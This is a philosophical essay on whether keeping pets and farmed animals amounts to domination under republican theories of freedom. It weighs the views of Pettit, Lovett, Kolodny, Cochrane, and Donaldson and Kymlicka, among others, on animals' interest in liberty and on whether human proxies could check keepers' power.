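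Keepers get little comfort from Simpson's argument. The spaniel's owners do not need to recruit a mob to kill her, because either adult in the house could legally have a vet put her down this afternoon. Even if nobody can be completely free of domination, some individuals may be under much more of it than others, and republicans could aim to reduce it. Simpson rejects this fallback because he thinks group violence is easier and more dangerous than readers in safe, prosperous countries imagine. He may be right about minorities in places with weak governments, but the spaniel's neighbours still have less power over her than her owners do, because they would have to conspire and break the law to kill her.

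### Distant threats and wild animals

Under the republican standard, people can also be unfree because of someone they have never heard of. In 2003 the philosopher Gerald Gaus gave the example of a former Soviet general in Ukraine who secretly kept some nuclear missiles through the 1990s and maintained them as a hobby, never thinking of firing them. Gaus admits that everyone was a little less secure than they believed, but finds it absurd to say that they were less free, or that their freedom increased when the general gave the missiles up.

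Some republicans exclude the general by saying that domination requires a social relationship, in which people take one another into account when deciding what to do. Bryan (2021), in *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats*, rejects this reply because people can be in someone's power without realising it, and they would have good reason to start worrying about what the general wanted if they found out about him. Bryan therefore accepts that the general makes people less free and tries to show that this is not absurd. For Bryan, a threat counts only if it is serious enough to affect someone's standing as a citizen and possible without a transformation of human nature or society.

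Within those limits, Bryan treats a distant threat as a sign that some protection is missing. He takes the general's power as evidence that governments have failed to keep track of old weapons or to enforce the law across borders. He responds in the same way to Paul Sagar's example of OPEC, whose oil-exporting countries could sharply raise prices for the whole world. Sagar thought it implausible that this possibility makes everyone unfree, whereas Bryan takes it as a reason to reform the global economy. This answer is consistent, but Bryan acknowledges that such extensive protections might leave voters with little to decide. It also makes calling a pet unfree a much less serious accusation, because nearly everyone on earth would be unfree too, on account of oil producers and rogue generals.

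Bryan's method helps explain which missing protections a republican might want for the spaniel, above all a law that stops her owners from having her killed. But Bryan counts only threats to people's standing as citizens, and the spaniel has no such standing to lose. Either the method does not apply to her, or her lack of standing is the first problem it would reveal. Paez, who wants basic rights for animals, would choose the second answer.

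Paez claims that even wild animals are at humanity's mercy. Pettit distinguishes having power from possibly acquiring it, which suggests that the claim is true of fewer animals than Paez thinks. Humanity as a whole is not an agent and cannot decide to do anything, but a landowner with a rifle has power over the foxes in his wood, and so does a government that can order a cull. A fish in a deep ocean trench may be safe from everyone for now, although somebody could build the equipment to reach it.

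Releasing pets may not free them from domination. A spaniel left on a moor would be as exposed to strangers as foxes are. She would probably also go hungry, and though hunger is not itself domination, it would make her depend on the first stranger who offered her food.

### Is the real complaint about inferiority?

On Kolodny's rival view, the slave's real complaint is that he is another person's inferior, and the master's power to interfere matters because it helps make him inferior. Kolodny calls the value at stake "noninferiority" in *The Pecking Order* (2024), a short account of his 2023 book of the same name.

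Wilson (2024), reviewing *The Pecking Order*, explains that Kolodny traces hierarchy to inequalities of power, authority and regard. Regard includes courtesy and other people's willingness to serve one's interests. These inequalities are less objectionable, or not objectionable at all, if they are brief, limited in scope or easy to escape, or if the same people meet as equals elsewhere in life. For example, a driving instructor may give a friend orders for an hour and then play chess with him as an equal that evening.

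This theory avoids most of the cases that create problems for republicans. The gentle giant does not rank above neighbours who never defer to him, and Gaus's general does not rank above the people his missiles could reach, because he has no dealings with them. Kolodny also holds that people can be inferior only to other individuals, so a group that might one day join forces does not subordinate anyone just by existing. He still has to account for the officials of a powerful state, who do give people orders. He argues that they do not rank above citizens if, among other conditions, they use their power only for the reasons that justify their office.

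Pettit argues that a master's power over someone is a fact about the actual world, even if it concerns what the master could do, so republicans are not preoccupied with imaginary worlds in which he turns nasty. Pettit also objects that Kolodny's account makes inferiority too easy to escape. On that account, a stronger person subordinates a weaker one by using his power, by welcoming or exploiting it, or by receiving the other's fear or gratitude. Torvald could therefore solve Nora's problem by regretting his power and declining to use it, even if marriage law stayed the same. Pettit finds it stranger still that Nora might have a duty to be defiant, and might be to blame for her own subordination if she were not.

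The point about Torvald will persuade anyone who already thinks that his change of heart would leave Nora unfree. Someone who doubts that unused power matters can accept that he has put things right, at least for as long as he means it. Pettit concedes that Kolodny can still favour reforming the law, because taking away a husband's power makes it harder for him to treat his wife as an inferior. So Pettit and Kolodny disagree less about what to do for Nora than about whether she still has a complaint once Torvald has truly changed.

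Kolodny describes the claim against inferiority as a claim that persons have, which seems to exclude animals. Without that restriction, the spaniel would fit the theory surprisingly well. She has a close relationship with particular people, who use their power over her every day. The relationship lasts all her life, she cannot leave it, and it covers nearly everything she does. She also submits to their power, lowering her head when they scold her. Her owners could not follow Torvald's example and stop using their power, because the law requires them to control her and she needs them to feed her. A complaint about her inferiority would therefore not depend on unused power, so critics of keeping animals could make it without the first premise.

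Whether she has such a complaint depends on whether low rank can be bad for a dog in itself. Kolodny believes that people's dislike of inferiority comes from the pecking orders of other social animals, but that symbols and self-consciousness have changed it almost beyond recognition. A hen near the bottom of a pecking order may lose food and feathers, but these are ordinary harms and don't show that the hen minds her rank. A human slave can understand that his master and his neighbours think he counts for less than they do. The spaniel can fear a raised voice without having any such thought, and the people around her may treat her needs as more urgent than their own.

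The theory would also rank animals' claims in an odd order. The spaniel's relationship with her owners is personal, so she would have the clearest claim. A hen in a flock of thousands may have no individual relationship with the farmer, although he will almost certainly send her to slaughter. A fox that never meets anyone would have no claim. In *Replies*, Kolodny responds to Elena Icardi, who thinks his account misses a kind of objectionable power that the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke calls "systemic domination". The flock may be an example of what Icardi has in mind, since the hens are at the farmer's mercy even if he has never looked at them individually and thought of himself as their superior.

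## Whether animals have an interest in not being dominated

The argument's second premise is that animals can be unfree in the republican sense and have an interest in avoiding this. The first claim is fairly easy to accept. A spaniel can choose between the sofa and the garden, but her owners can take either option away whenever they like. Even the political theorist Alasdair Cochrane, a leading critic of the premise, agrees that a pet dog lacks freedom, though he denies that this is bad for the dog in itself.

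### Cochrane's argument from autonomy

Cochrane (2009), in *Do animals have an interest in liberty?*, treats an interest as a part of someone's well-being, something that makes their life go better or worse for them. To have an interest in republican liberty, one's life must go better when nobody has arbitrary power over it. The interest is intrinsic if liberty improves the life by itself. It is instrumental if liberty only helps to bring other good things, such as pleasure or relief from pain. Cochrane then argues as follows:

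1. Liberty is good in itself only for autonomous beings, those that can frame, revise and pursue their own conception of a good life.
2. Most animals have desires and act on them, but they cannot reflect on those desires and change them in the light of what they value.
3. Most animals are therefore not autonomous.
4. So liberty is not good in itself for most animals, and losing it harms them only if they suffer or miss some other good as a result.

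Cochrane supports the first step with two examples of people who are contented but unfree. In the film *The Truman Show*, Truman Burbank has good friends and a loving wife, and does not know that they are actors in a television programme about him. The other example is a slave who has been brought up to believe that she is worth less than her master, and who wants above all to serve him. Truman has plenty of pleasure and the slave gets what she wants, yet most people think both would be better off free. Cochrane concludes that liberty must matter to them for some other reason, which is that they could have chosen their own lives and others have chosen for them.

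Cochrane thinks animals have no choice about how to live that people could take away. Breeding and raising a child to be a gymnast would harm her by imposing a way of life on her. Training a horse bred for show-jumping need not harm it, because it could never have made plans of its own, provided nobody hurts it or makes it do anything dangerous. Cochrane is less sure about great apes, whales and dolphins. Some anecdotes describe gorillas expressing regret, which seems to require reflection, but some experiments suggest that even great apes cannot restrain their immediate desires. He suggests that people should perhaps assume, as a precaution, that confining these animals harms them.

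Cochrane's view still limits how keepers may treat animals. As Schmidt (2015) explains in *Why Animals have an Interest in Freedom*, Cochrane believes that animals have rights not to suffer and not to be killed, and he opposes farming them for food. On his view, the spaniel's owners would wrong her by having her killed, but she loses nothing merely because they have the power to do so.

Cochrane also rejects two arguments that animals have an intrinsic interest in liberty, neither of which requires them to be capable of reflection. The philosopher Tom Regan attributes "preference autonomy" to animals, the ability to act to satisfy their desires. Cochrane replies that a well-treated dog can act on its desires for food, comfort, company and exercise without being free. Other philosophers, including Paul Taylor, hold that it is good for animals to live as their species naturally does. Cochrane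 thinks this confuses being a fine example of a species with having a good life. It is natural for stags to fight over territory, but a stag who loses and is badly wounded is no better off for having behaved naturally.

In answering Regan, Cochrane contrasts the dog with a slave who has a kindly master and who, he says, cannot frame and pursue her own conception of a good life. That is true of a slave whose master directs her life, but the master in the standard republican example leaves his slaves alone. With his permission, one of them could study astronomy for some years, decide that weaving suited her better, and devote herself to that instead. She would meet Cochrane's definition of autonomy and still be dominated. Autonomy alone therefore does not explain why unused power is bad, even for people. Perhaps a plan is not fully a person's own if someone else can cancel it, or perhaps nobody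 can live by another's permission and still be his equal. Both explanations are plausible for people, but it is hard to see how either would apply to a dog.

### Freedom as a means to a good life

Schmidt argues that freedom should guide how people treat animals even if it is only a means to their welfare. He does not try to show that animals have an intrinsic interest in freedom. Aiming at welfare directly, without regard to freedom, works only if the keeper knows what will be good for the animal, and keepers often do not.

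Schmidt gives several reasons to leave animals more options than they seem to need. Their wants change as they age, and a grown pig needs different things from a piglet. People cannot ask animals what they want, and animals of the same species differ. One cat may be happy to stay indoors every day, but that does not justify locking all cats in.

Animals also do better when they have some control over what happens to them. Schmidt cites a 1967 experiment in which Martin Seligman and Steve Maier gave electric shocks to two groups of dogs. The dogs in one group could end the shocks for both groups by pressing a panel, so all the dogs received the same shocks. Those with the panel recovered quickly, but the others later showed "learned helplessness", a passivity that can carry over into quite different situations.

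This is good evidence that control matters to dogs, because both groups received the same shocks but only one could control them. But the dogs could notice whether pressing the panel worked, and the helpless group's welfare suffered, which Cochrane would count as a harm too. The experiment gives no reason to think that a dog is worse off because of a power that nobody has ever used on her.

Schmidt defends a view of freedom as a range of opportunities. He sets aside republican freedom, which he classes as a matter of social and legal status, and asks why animals should care about people's power to interfere if nobody exercises it. His model of a free companion animal is Tommy, a dog who lived on Schmidt's street in Santiago de Chile when Schmidt was an exchange student. A family fed Tommy, but he came and went as he pleased. He barked at passing cars, visited the neighbours and sometimes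 walked Schmidt home from the top of the street.

Tommy had many more opportunities than the spaniel, but he was no less dominated than she is if nothing prevented the family from shutting him in for good, or a stranger from driving off with him. Anyone who wishes the spaniel could live like Tommy is probably thinking about her opportunities rather than her keepers' power.

### Control as a part of well-being

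Healey and Pepper think that self-determination, meaning an individual's control over its own body, actions and surroundings, is both a means to well-being and a part of it for any creature that can act on its own desires. They take the idea from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, who set it out in a 2004 essay on people with permanent dementia. Shiffrin complains that theories of autonomy concerned only with life plans neglect "the basic value of being in control of one's experience". Nobody else can live through our experiences for us, so it is fitting that we choose them ourselves where we can.

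Healey and Pepper support this with ordinary judgements about people. Adults have a right not to be touched against their will, and the reason seems more immediate than any threat to their life plans. Other people also have no right to stop an adult from eating a third chocolate bar or having another beer, even though the decision may well be bad for that adult and hardly expresses a conception of the good life. If control matters in such small decisions, it could matter to animals too, since most of their decisions are about food, rest, play and company.

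The chocolate bar example is weaker evidence than it looks. Most parents would take the third bar away from a four-year-old, and a sensible owner would take the first one away from a dog. Cochrane can say that adults have a right to decide for themselves because they are autonomous, and that this right covers even trivial decisions. Unwanted touching is a better example, because a small child or a confused old man seems to have a complaint when someone holds him down for no good reason. But he will usually also be frightened, so a theory that counts only welfare can explain much of the complaint.

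In Justice Everywhere's *Free as a Bird?*, Pepper tries to separate control from welfare by considering wild animals that might be safer in captivity. Pepper thinks they still have an interest in living their own lives, just as people may get face tattoos or date serial cheaters at their own risk. Pepper also quotes Regan on a captive wolf that is fed regularly by its keeper but misses the satisfaction of hunting with its pack. But that satisfaction is part of the wolf's welfare, so Cochrane can agree that the wolf has lost something. The animals that would be safer in captivity are a better test, because freedom might leave them worse off overall. Readers who care only about how an animal's life feels may conclude that such an animal should be captured.

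In *Animals Do Have an Interest in Liberty* (2016), Valéry Giroux objects to the positive conception of liberty behind Cochrane's argument, on which being free means governing oneself, and favours the negative or republican conception. Giroux suggests that any being capable of agency has an interest in liberty, and that a right to be free should protect it. On this view, animals don't need to reflect on their lives to have that interest. But the negative and republican conceptions need separate defences, because while any agent has an obvious reason to want nobody in its way, it is much less obvious that every agent has a reason to mind someone who could get in its way but never does.

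### Assent and dissent

An interest in control can give others demanding duties. Pepper and Healey, in *Interspecies Justice* (2021), argue that an animal has a right to decide a matter if it is competent to do so and its interest in deciding is strong enough to give others a duty. Competence depends on the matter. A person may be competent to drive but not to prove theorems, and a patient may be competent to decide about a mild sedative but not about a complicated course of treatment.

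Their main example is Esther, a 650-pound pig who lives in a house and likes to root in the garden, play with her toys and lie in the sun. They think Esther has a significant interest in deciding when to eat, which toys to play with and whether anyone grooms her. Where she also has the right to decide, people may not override her choice for her own good, just as a surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, even to save the patient's life.

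Esther cannot consent to grooming. According to Pepper and Healey, this is mainly because she cannot form or communicate the intentions about rights and duties that consent requires, rather than because she lacks information. She can still assent by willingly taking part and dissent by refusing. If she is competent to decide about brushing and walks away from the brush, her companions have to stop.

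This gives animals a real say in how people treat them, but it is hard to extend to power that nobody uses. Esther can refuse the brush because someone is holding it in front of her, but she cannot dissent from a law that lets her companions sell her, because she does not know about it and nobody is doing anything to her that she could resist.

### Powers the dog does not know about

Suppose Healey and Pepper are right that control is part of a dog's well-being. The spaniel's owners then set back her interests a little each time they drag her away from a smell. It does not follow that their power to sell her also sets back her interests if they never consider using it.

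Paez, in *A republic for all sentients* (2022), tries to show that social freedom can benefit animals even if they have no free will. Paez asks what makes freedom a desirable property of choices, and then argues that the choices of any sentient agent can have that property. In *Wild Animal Ethics*, a later paper, Paez writes of securing wild animals against "control-undermining interferences", which suggests that the answer has to do with control. The argument might go like this. Choices are valuable because they let an agent shape what happens to it according to what it wants. An agent needs wants and some ability to act on them to do this, but it does not have to reflect on its wants. If someone else has unchecked power over the choice, the outcome also depends on what that person wants. The agent, human or animal, therefore has less control.

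A doorkeeper who could shut a door but leaves it open has what Pettit calls "standby" control over whoever walks through. If a spaniel's owners have standby control over the garden door, she does not fully control whether she goes out, even when the door is open. So if having control is good for her, her owners' power to shut the door leaves her with less of that good.

"Control" can mean two things. When the spaniel trots through the open door, she has control in the sense that she does what she wants and nobody has forced any experience on her. But she lacks the final say over whether she may go. In a 2014 chapter that Healey and Pepper quote, Cochrane denies that animals have "an intrinsic interest in having ultimate control over their own lives". The examples of Esther, Regan's wolf and the dogs with the panel don't contradict him, because they all concern control that an animal actually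 exercises. Paez and Pettit give good reasons to think that a dominated dog lacks the final say, but they still have to show that she would be better off with it.

For people, it is easier to see what is bad about lacking the final say. They may flatter whoever has it, like the tenant who laughs at her landlord's jokes, and after some years they may think less of themselves. The spaniel knows about some of the powers her owners use every day, such as opening the door and filling her bowl, and she begs from them. But she does not know that they could advertise her for sale tonight, so this power cannot make her afraid, make her flatter anyone or damage her self-respect.

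Kendrick (2018), in *Autonomy, Slavery, and Companion Animals*, explains the difference by distinguishing two kinds of liberty. "Preference liberty" is the freedom to satisfy the preferences one actually has, which Kendrick thinks is valuable to animals. "Autonomous liberty" is the ability to satisfy preferences one might have, whether or not one has them. This is in effect the freedom Berlin described with his image of open doors. Kendrick considers its restriction the core wrong of slavery but thinks it is meaningless for animals, and so concludes that keeping a pet is not akin to keeping a slave, although it is often wrong for other reasons.

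This probably goes too far. A spaniel who ignores other dogs now may want company next year, and a fence that never bothered her will then matter. As Schmidt's point about changing wants suggests, she has a reason to have more options than she now uses, because she may want to use them later. But that reason does not give her a stake in whether her owners have the power to remove options that they will in fact leave her for the rest of her life.

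Her ignorance alone does not settle the question. Truman is just as ignorant, and Cochrane himself thinks that Truman's life is worse than Truman realizes. But Truman could learn the truth and then object to how others had treated him, whereas nobody could tell the spaniel anything that would change how she saw the past year. She will never make a complaint herself, so any complaint on her behalf has to rest on an account of what is good for her. Canavan (2026), in *Interspecies Freedom*, a doctoral thesis at Lund University, describes freedom as a relation that enables humans and other animals to flourish without domination, but the spaniel seems to flourish under domination.

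Her ignorance could also make her suffer more if her owners did use their power. Schmidt quotes the theologian Andrew Linzey, who points out that captured wild animals do not know why people have taken them or what will happen next, and so may suffer more than a person who understood the situation. A spaniel given to strangers would be in a similar position. She therefore has a strong interest in staying where she is, and in any law that makes losing her home less likely. Carter and Kramer can recognise this interest too, because it concerns how likely she is to lose her home. The argument depends on her also having an interest in being free of her owners' power even if they were certain never to use it, and that has not been shown.

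### Free choices or free persons

Republican theorists disagree about whether freedom belongs primarily to choices or to persons, and the answer makes a large difference to animals. Pettit and Frank Lovett debate the question with citizens in mind. In *Freedom in the Well-ordered Republic* (2025), Pettit complains that Lovett focuses too exclusively on free choices and should make room for free persons. Lovett replies in *The freedom of choice and persons in republican theory* (2025) that speaking of free choices is better for most purposes other than rhetoric.

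In Lovett's usage, animals can easily count as free or unfree, because they make choices all day. Paez also begins from choices. Pettit, however, allows that dominating a choice may always be bad to some extent but thinks it is clearly objectionable only when it affects the basic liberties. A defender of animals would have to list the basic liberties for dogs, which might include moving about, resting, finding company and refusing to be handled.

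The gravest powers, to sell a dog or to kill her, are also hard to describe as power over her choices. A spaniel cannot choose who owns her. Like the bedridden woman who cannot take a walk, she is not a candidate for freedom in that choice, so her owners' power to sell her does not dominate her in it. That power dominates her only through the smaller choices a sale would take away, such as sleeping on her usual sofa or visiting the dog next door. The power to kill her dominates her in the same way, since killing her would take away all of these smaller choices.

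If freedom belongs first to persons, it is a status, like that of the Roman *liber*. Pettit prefers this view partly because free persons are supposed to be equally free, and adding up their free choices would give each a different total, which would also be very hard to calculate. On this view, free persons need a range of protected choices that everyone can exercise together, and enough security to pass the eyeball test.

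The test concerns mutual respect between people who can recognise one another as equals. A dog and her owner cannot do this, however well the law protects her. The basic rights Paez proposes could give her many of a free citizen's protections without making her a member of a society of equals. Pettit does not rule out extending the status of free citizen beyond able-minded adults, but he does not explain what it would mean for anyone else.

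The status view has one advantage for critics of keeping animals, which is that it easily explains why unused power matters. A slave has the same low status whether his master is cruel, kind or away on a long voyage. The view that starts from choices includes animals more easily, but it has more trouble explaining what they lose when their keeper leaves all their options open. Critics of benevolent keeping need to show both that a dog can have an interest in not being dominated and that its keeper's power matters even when unused, and neither view readily supports both claims.

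### Infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities

Some humans cannot form a conception of the good either. Cochrane gives children and mentally disabled people as examples of people without the capacity for autonomy, which is why others may sometimes override their wishes for their own good. His argument seems to imply that liberty is only instrumentally valuable to a human who will never acquire this capacity.

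Imagine a country where families legally own relatives with severe cognitive disabilities and may sell them or have them painlessly killed. Peter, a thirty-year-old man with such a disability, lives there with parents who adore him and would never sell or kill him. He is happy and will never understand the law. Most people would still think the law wrongs him. If it does, it is hard to explain why a similar law does not wrong a pet spaniel, unless being human matters in itself.

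A baby would be a less useful comparison because she will probably grow up to make plans of her own, which gives other people a reason to keep her options open until then. She may also learn what her parents could have done to her and object to having been in their power, which Peter and the spaniel will never do.

Cochrane could explain most of the reaction to Peter's case without attributing to Peter an intrinsic interest in liberty. Other families may be less devoted than his, and even loving parents can change. Peter also has strong interests in staying alive and remaining at home that the law ought to protect. These reasons apply to animals too, and Cochrane already accepts that animals have a right not to be killed.

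But many people would object to the law even if it covered only Peter's family and his parents were certain never to use it. They would say that nobody may own him. This objection concerns his moral standing, and it may be sound even if his parents' power does not make his life any worse. A critic could make the same objection for the spaniel and give up the claim that unused power is bad for her. That would preserve the conclusion of the argument against keeping her, but it would replace the second premise with one about what people may claim over another creature, and the new premise would need its own defence.

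Healey and Pepper take a similar view. They hold that others may make decisions for young children and people with dementia, within limits, but may not use them for other people's purposes, because each has their own life to lead. They say the same of most pets. This principle would forbid Peter's parents to sell him but would let them decide when he goes to bed and whether he sees a dentist. Somebody has to make those decisions, and the most disturbing feature of the imagined law may be that nobody could overrule his parents if they decided badly.

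## Whether anyone can check the keeper on the animal's behalf

If the spaniel's owners decide to sell her or have her humanely killed, nobody can overrule them, just as nobody can overrule Peter's parents in the imagined country where families own their disabled relatives. According to the argument's third premise, such power is part of keeping animals, but it may only be part of the present law. If someone could reliably check keepers on the animals' behalf, people might go on living with dogs, and perhaps with hens, without being their masters. Republicans disagree about what kind of check would be enough.

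### Contestation or enforced rules

For Pettit, power stops being arbitrary only when the people subject to it can control it. They can do this through a representative, such as a member of parliament who challenges a minister for them, as long as they can vote that representative out. Frank Lovett asks for less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that power is not arbitrary to the extent that effective rules, procedures or goals reliably control it and everyone concerned knows what they are. These constraints must hold through many changes of circumstance, so a master's good mood does not count as one. But the judge who enforces them need not answer to the people the constraints protect. A landlord who must persuade a tribunal before evicting anyone would lack arbitrary power even if the tribunal never heard the tenant, provided it applied known rules impartially.

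In *What counts as arbitrary power?*, Lovett presents this as a departure from the main republican view. Critics usually group Christian List with Lovett because List's *Republican freedom and the rule of law* (2006) builds a rule-of-law requirement into republican freedom.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) quotes Lovett's example of a society where one group has all the power. The other groups are too weak to challenge it, so they ask only that it write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them. The powerful group agrees because it will design the rules to suit itself. Lovett thinks this change reduces domination, even though the weaker groups had no part in making the rules.

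On Pettit's account, animals seem certain to be dominated, because a dog cannot vote, sue or dismiss a lawyer who represents her badly. On Lovett's account, a good law with honest inspectors might be enough to free her. Present welfare law would not be enough, because it leaves sale and humane killing to the keeper's discretion, but Parliament could regulate those too.

However, the rules need not be kind. Suppose Parliament required every farmer to slaughter his hens at exactly seventy-two weeks. The farmer would lose his discretion over when they die, and on Lovett's account he would dominate them less. The hens would gain nothing, and some would die sooner than their farmer would have chosen.

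The requirement that everyone concerned should know the rules also fits animals awkwardly. Lovett includes it so that people know where they stand and can plan, but no law can help a dog like Fern do either. For animals, one could require only that their keepers know the rules.

### Feudalism and apartheid

The political theorist Marcel Wissenburg argued in 2014 that no reform could make relations between humans and animals republican. As Allen and von Essen explain his view, humans can ascribe rights to animals, but animals cannot claim those rights and are even less able to perform the duties of a citizen. Wissenburg thinks feudalism is a better comparison. Each kind of animal would have its own place and unequal rights, and humans would take responsibility for harmony among them all, much as a brain does for a body. He calls this order "animal inclusive" but "non-egalitarian", and it would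 still be domination even if it were benevolent.

Allen and von Essen point out that Wissenburg's feudalism fails Pettit's test but could pass Lovett's. Officials might assign each species its rights after carefully considering its interests, and an independent agency might stop anyone from breaking the rules. If Lovett is right, the animals would not be dominated.

Gwilym Blunt's objection to Lovett in *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination* (2015) concerns people, but it applies here too. Blunt imagines an idealised version of apartheid South Africa in which the white minority writes laws that keep everyone else out of politics, good jobs, and certain parks and beaches. It publishes these laws and sets up independent courts that enforce them impartially, including against whites. Black South Africans know exactly what anyone may do to them, and they can go to court if a white person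 goes further. On Lovett's account they are not dominated, which most people would find hard to believe.

Blunt makes the same point with a robber who says "your money or your life" and has brought an accomplice. If the robber shoots a victim who has handed over the money, the accomplice will hit the robber with a rubber cosh. The victim now has a known rule and someone to enforce it, and can plan accordingly. But the robber imposed the rule with the accomplice's help. Blunt concludes that someone can be free of arbitrary power within a relationship and still be subject to arbitrary power over its terms.

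Blunt reports two replies from Lovett. The first is that domination is not the only wrong, so one can condemn the idealised apartheid as unfair without calling it domination. The second is that if non-domination meant democratic control by definition, the claim that democracy reduces domination would be trivially true, when it ought to be a discovery about politics. The second reply has some force. The first is less convincing, since the apartheid laws seem wrong precisely because one group dictated them to another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lovett's more recent work allows almost any public constraint to count towards reducing domination. That view is easier to accept, because it implies that the regime is better than a lawless one without implying that its subjects are free.

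The law on laying hens has the structure that worries Blunt, in which humans both write the rules and enforce them. An inspector can make a farmer provide the required length of feeding trough, but has no power to demand more than the rule does or to stop the farmer from killing the hens afterwards.

### Proxies who contest the rules

Allen and von Essen think Lovett and List gave the third party too small a role. Their enforcer makes sure people follow the rules but never questions the rules. A proxy acting for the hens could take a farmer to court for breaking the regulations, and could also argue before a minister or a parliamentary committee that the regulations should change.

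Unlike voters, though, animals can't choose or remove their representatives. Allen and von Essen test their proposal with another version of apartheid, in which black people have representatives who may challenge any rule, but only whites may choose the representatives or serve as them. These whites sincerely believe they are acting in black people's best interests. Allen and von Essen say black people would still be dominated under this system, because it does not recognise that they could contest the rules or choose representatives for themselves.

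They argue that animals are different because animals really cannot do these things. They say that talk of feudalism is as misleading for animals as it would be for people with severe cognitive disabilities. Representation by unchosen proxies can be free of domination, provided there is good evidence that those represented cannot act politically for themselves, and the proxies' claims about their interests are defensible and open to challenge.

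The demand for evidence of incapacity matters because rulers have often called their subjects incapable. It should apply to each kind of decision separately, since a dog who cannot instruct a lawyer can still refuse to be brushed.

Wissenburg could accept nearly all of this and still call the arrangement feudal. A lord may be right to govern subjects who cannot govern themselves, but he still governs them. Allen and von Essen defend unchosen proxies by appealing to considered judgements about justice, but those judgements may show only that the power is justified, not that it is non-arbitrary in Pettit's sense. If the power lacks a check, the animal's incapacity does not provide one.

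Human proxies can check a keeper's power on an animal's behalf. If an advocate can get a tribunal to forbid a spaniel's sale, her owners no longer have an unchecked power to sell her, even if she understands none of this. Allen and von Essen are therefore right that proxies could free an animal from her keeper's arbitrary power. It is less clear that proxies could free her from the power of the humans who appoint them and write the rules.

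### Feeding wild boar

In a companion paper, *The Republican Zoopolis*, von Essen and Allen (2016) discuss a real dispute over Swedish hunters who put out food for wild boar. The food draws boar to places where hunters can shoot them, and hunters who feed boar kill three times as many as those who don't. The hunters also say that feeding saves boar from starving in winter. Farmers object because the growing boar population ruins crops, and ecologists mostly advise against interfering so much with what wild animals eat.

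Von Essen and Allen ask whether feeding serves the boar's good and whether anyone can hold the feeders to account. They identify the boar's good by watching what boar do, which includes rooting, foraging, wallowing and living in groups of related females. Feeding would damage this good if it spread disease, stopped boar from foraging or made them too trusting of people. They find no sign of these effects so far. The boar are still shy, and only one group uses a feeding station at a time. The only health concern Swedish wildlife managers have raised is tooth decay, from sugar beet and from pastries that people put out illegally.

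Von Essen and Allen advise against relying on the boar's ability to leave to show that they are not dominated. Boar eat almost anything, so they could give up the feeding station far more easily than a koala could give up eucalyptus. But they will automatically prefer rich food that is easy to get, and they cannot weigh up the relationship and decide to walk away from it. They also do not know that the people who bring the beet will shoot them.

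To describe the boar's position, von Essen and Allen weaken the definition of domination. They believe Pettit's version requires victims who can anticipate interference, as a slave does, so they count any arbitrary interference with a creature's good as a weak form of domination. They may have weakened the definition more than they needed to, because Pettit allows that people can be dominated without knowing it. Their version also covers only actual interference, so it would exclude one of their own examples, a guard in a wildlife park who leaves the animals alone but could do as he liked with them.

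The dispute shows how hard it is to speak for an animal. A hunter can say that boar are best served by plenty of food and a quick death, while an opponent can say that they are better off finding their own food away from people. Von Essen and Allen argue that no single person should settle this question for the boar, who cannot settle it themselves. They propose "mini-publics", small assemblies in which hunters, farmers, ecologists, officials and proxies for the boar would have to defend their claims against the scientific evidence and suspicions of self-interest. Hunters who say that regulation dominates them would have to defend that claim too. Von Essen and Allen take no position on whether the feeding should continue, and they accept that the boar might lose their food or their lives as a result of the decision.

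Sweden already has something like proxies. The national environmental agency rules on many hunting matters, and animal welfare organisations can effectively contest its rulings. A mini-public might give the boar less protection. Their proxy would be one of several members, and most of the others would want to shoot boar or keep them out of the maize. If those members can outvote the proxy, the proxy is consulted but has no power to check them.

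### Who chooses the proxies, and who checks them

Someone has to appoint the spaniel's advocate. Her owners would be a bad choice, since the advocate's job is to oppose them. A government department would be more independent, but one that also promotes farming would be a poor choice to appoint the hen's advocate. Animal welfare organisations often appoint themselves as advocates, which keeps them independent of farmers but leaves them answerable mainly to their donors. Donors may care more about dogs than about hens, and more about photogenic rescues than about the width of a perch.

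Each of these dangers has a partial remedy. The law could let several organisations bring cases, so that one could act if another failed to. It could also require advocates to publish their reasons and allow a court to remove those who neglect their clients. The animals' behaviour can also count against an advocate. An advocate who says that hens do not mind a barn can open a door to another barn and see where they go.

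But humans apply all these remedies. Voters have final control over members of parliament because they can remove those who betray them, whereas hens betrayed by an advocate are safe only if some other human notices and cares. The spaniel would be safer, but like Simpson's slave with three kind masters, it would still depend on goodwill, that of a whole society instead of one household.

Republicans can reply, as Pettit did about citizens and cyclists, that a large public would find it hard to join forces against anyone. This reply is fairly convincing for the spaniel, because few people want her dead and a tribunal would probably protect her. It is much less convincing for the hen, because most people eat eggs and have already coordinated against her through breeding companies, supermarkets and the law that permits her slaughter. Her advocate would have to persuade people who want cheap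 eggs, whereas an advocate for disabled people usually addresses a public that gains little by mistreating them.

The political theorist Sharon Krause argues in *Eco-Emancipation* (2023) that modern democracies restrain arbitrary power over people but do little to restrain human power over the rest of nature. She proposes rights and political representation for nonhuman beings, along with activism and a public culture of respect for nature. The culture seems necessary, because officials who regarded hens as egg machines would make poor use of any institution. But respect is a kind of goodwill, and Pettit does not accept goodwill as a check on power. Still, a whole society's respect for animals is harder to lose than one keeper's affection.

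### Animals as citizens

Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka would go beyond appointing advocates and make domesticated animals members of the political community. In *Zoopolis* (2011) they give all sentient animals basic rights, plus further rights that depend on each group's relationship to humans. They compare wild animals to sovereign nations, and animals such as city pigeons to resident foreigners. They treat dogs, hens and other domesticated animals as fellow citizens, with positive rights that may include a say in household decisions.

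Wissenburg's objection that animals cannot claim rights or perform duties assumes that citizens must act alone. Donaldson and Kymlicka think others can support an animal's agency, as they do for some disabled people. On this view, Canavan explains, the relationships an animal takes part in can make her a political subject even if she could not pass a test of reasoning. Trustees, ombudsmen and advocates would speak for her in public institutions, and the people who live with her would learn to recognise what she wants.

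Animals make some decisions together. According to GLOBALCIT, a research site on citizenship, the political cultures of twenty species of macaque range from highly despotic to fairly egalitarian, and the more egalitarian species share more decisions. This is evidence that animals can influence how they live with one another, and perhaps with people. A flock can show which field it prefers, and a dog can choose the route of her walk. But neither can hold a parliament to account, so citizenship reduces their dependence on proxies more in everyday matters than in decisions about sale and killing, which matter most to the argument.

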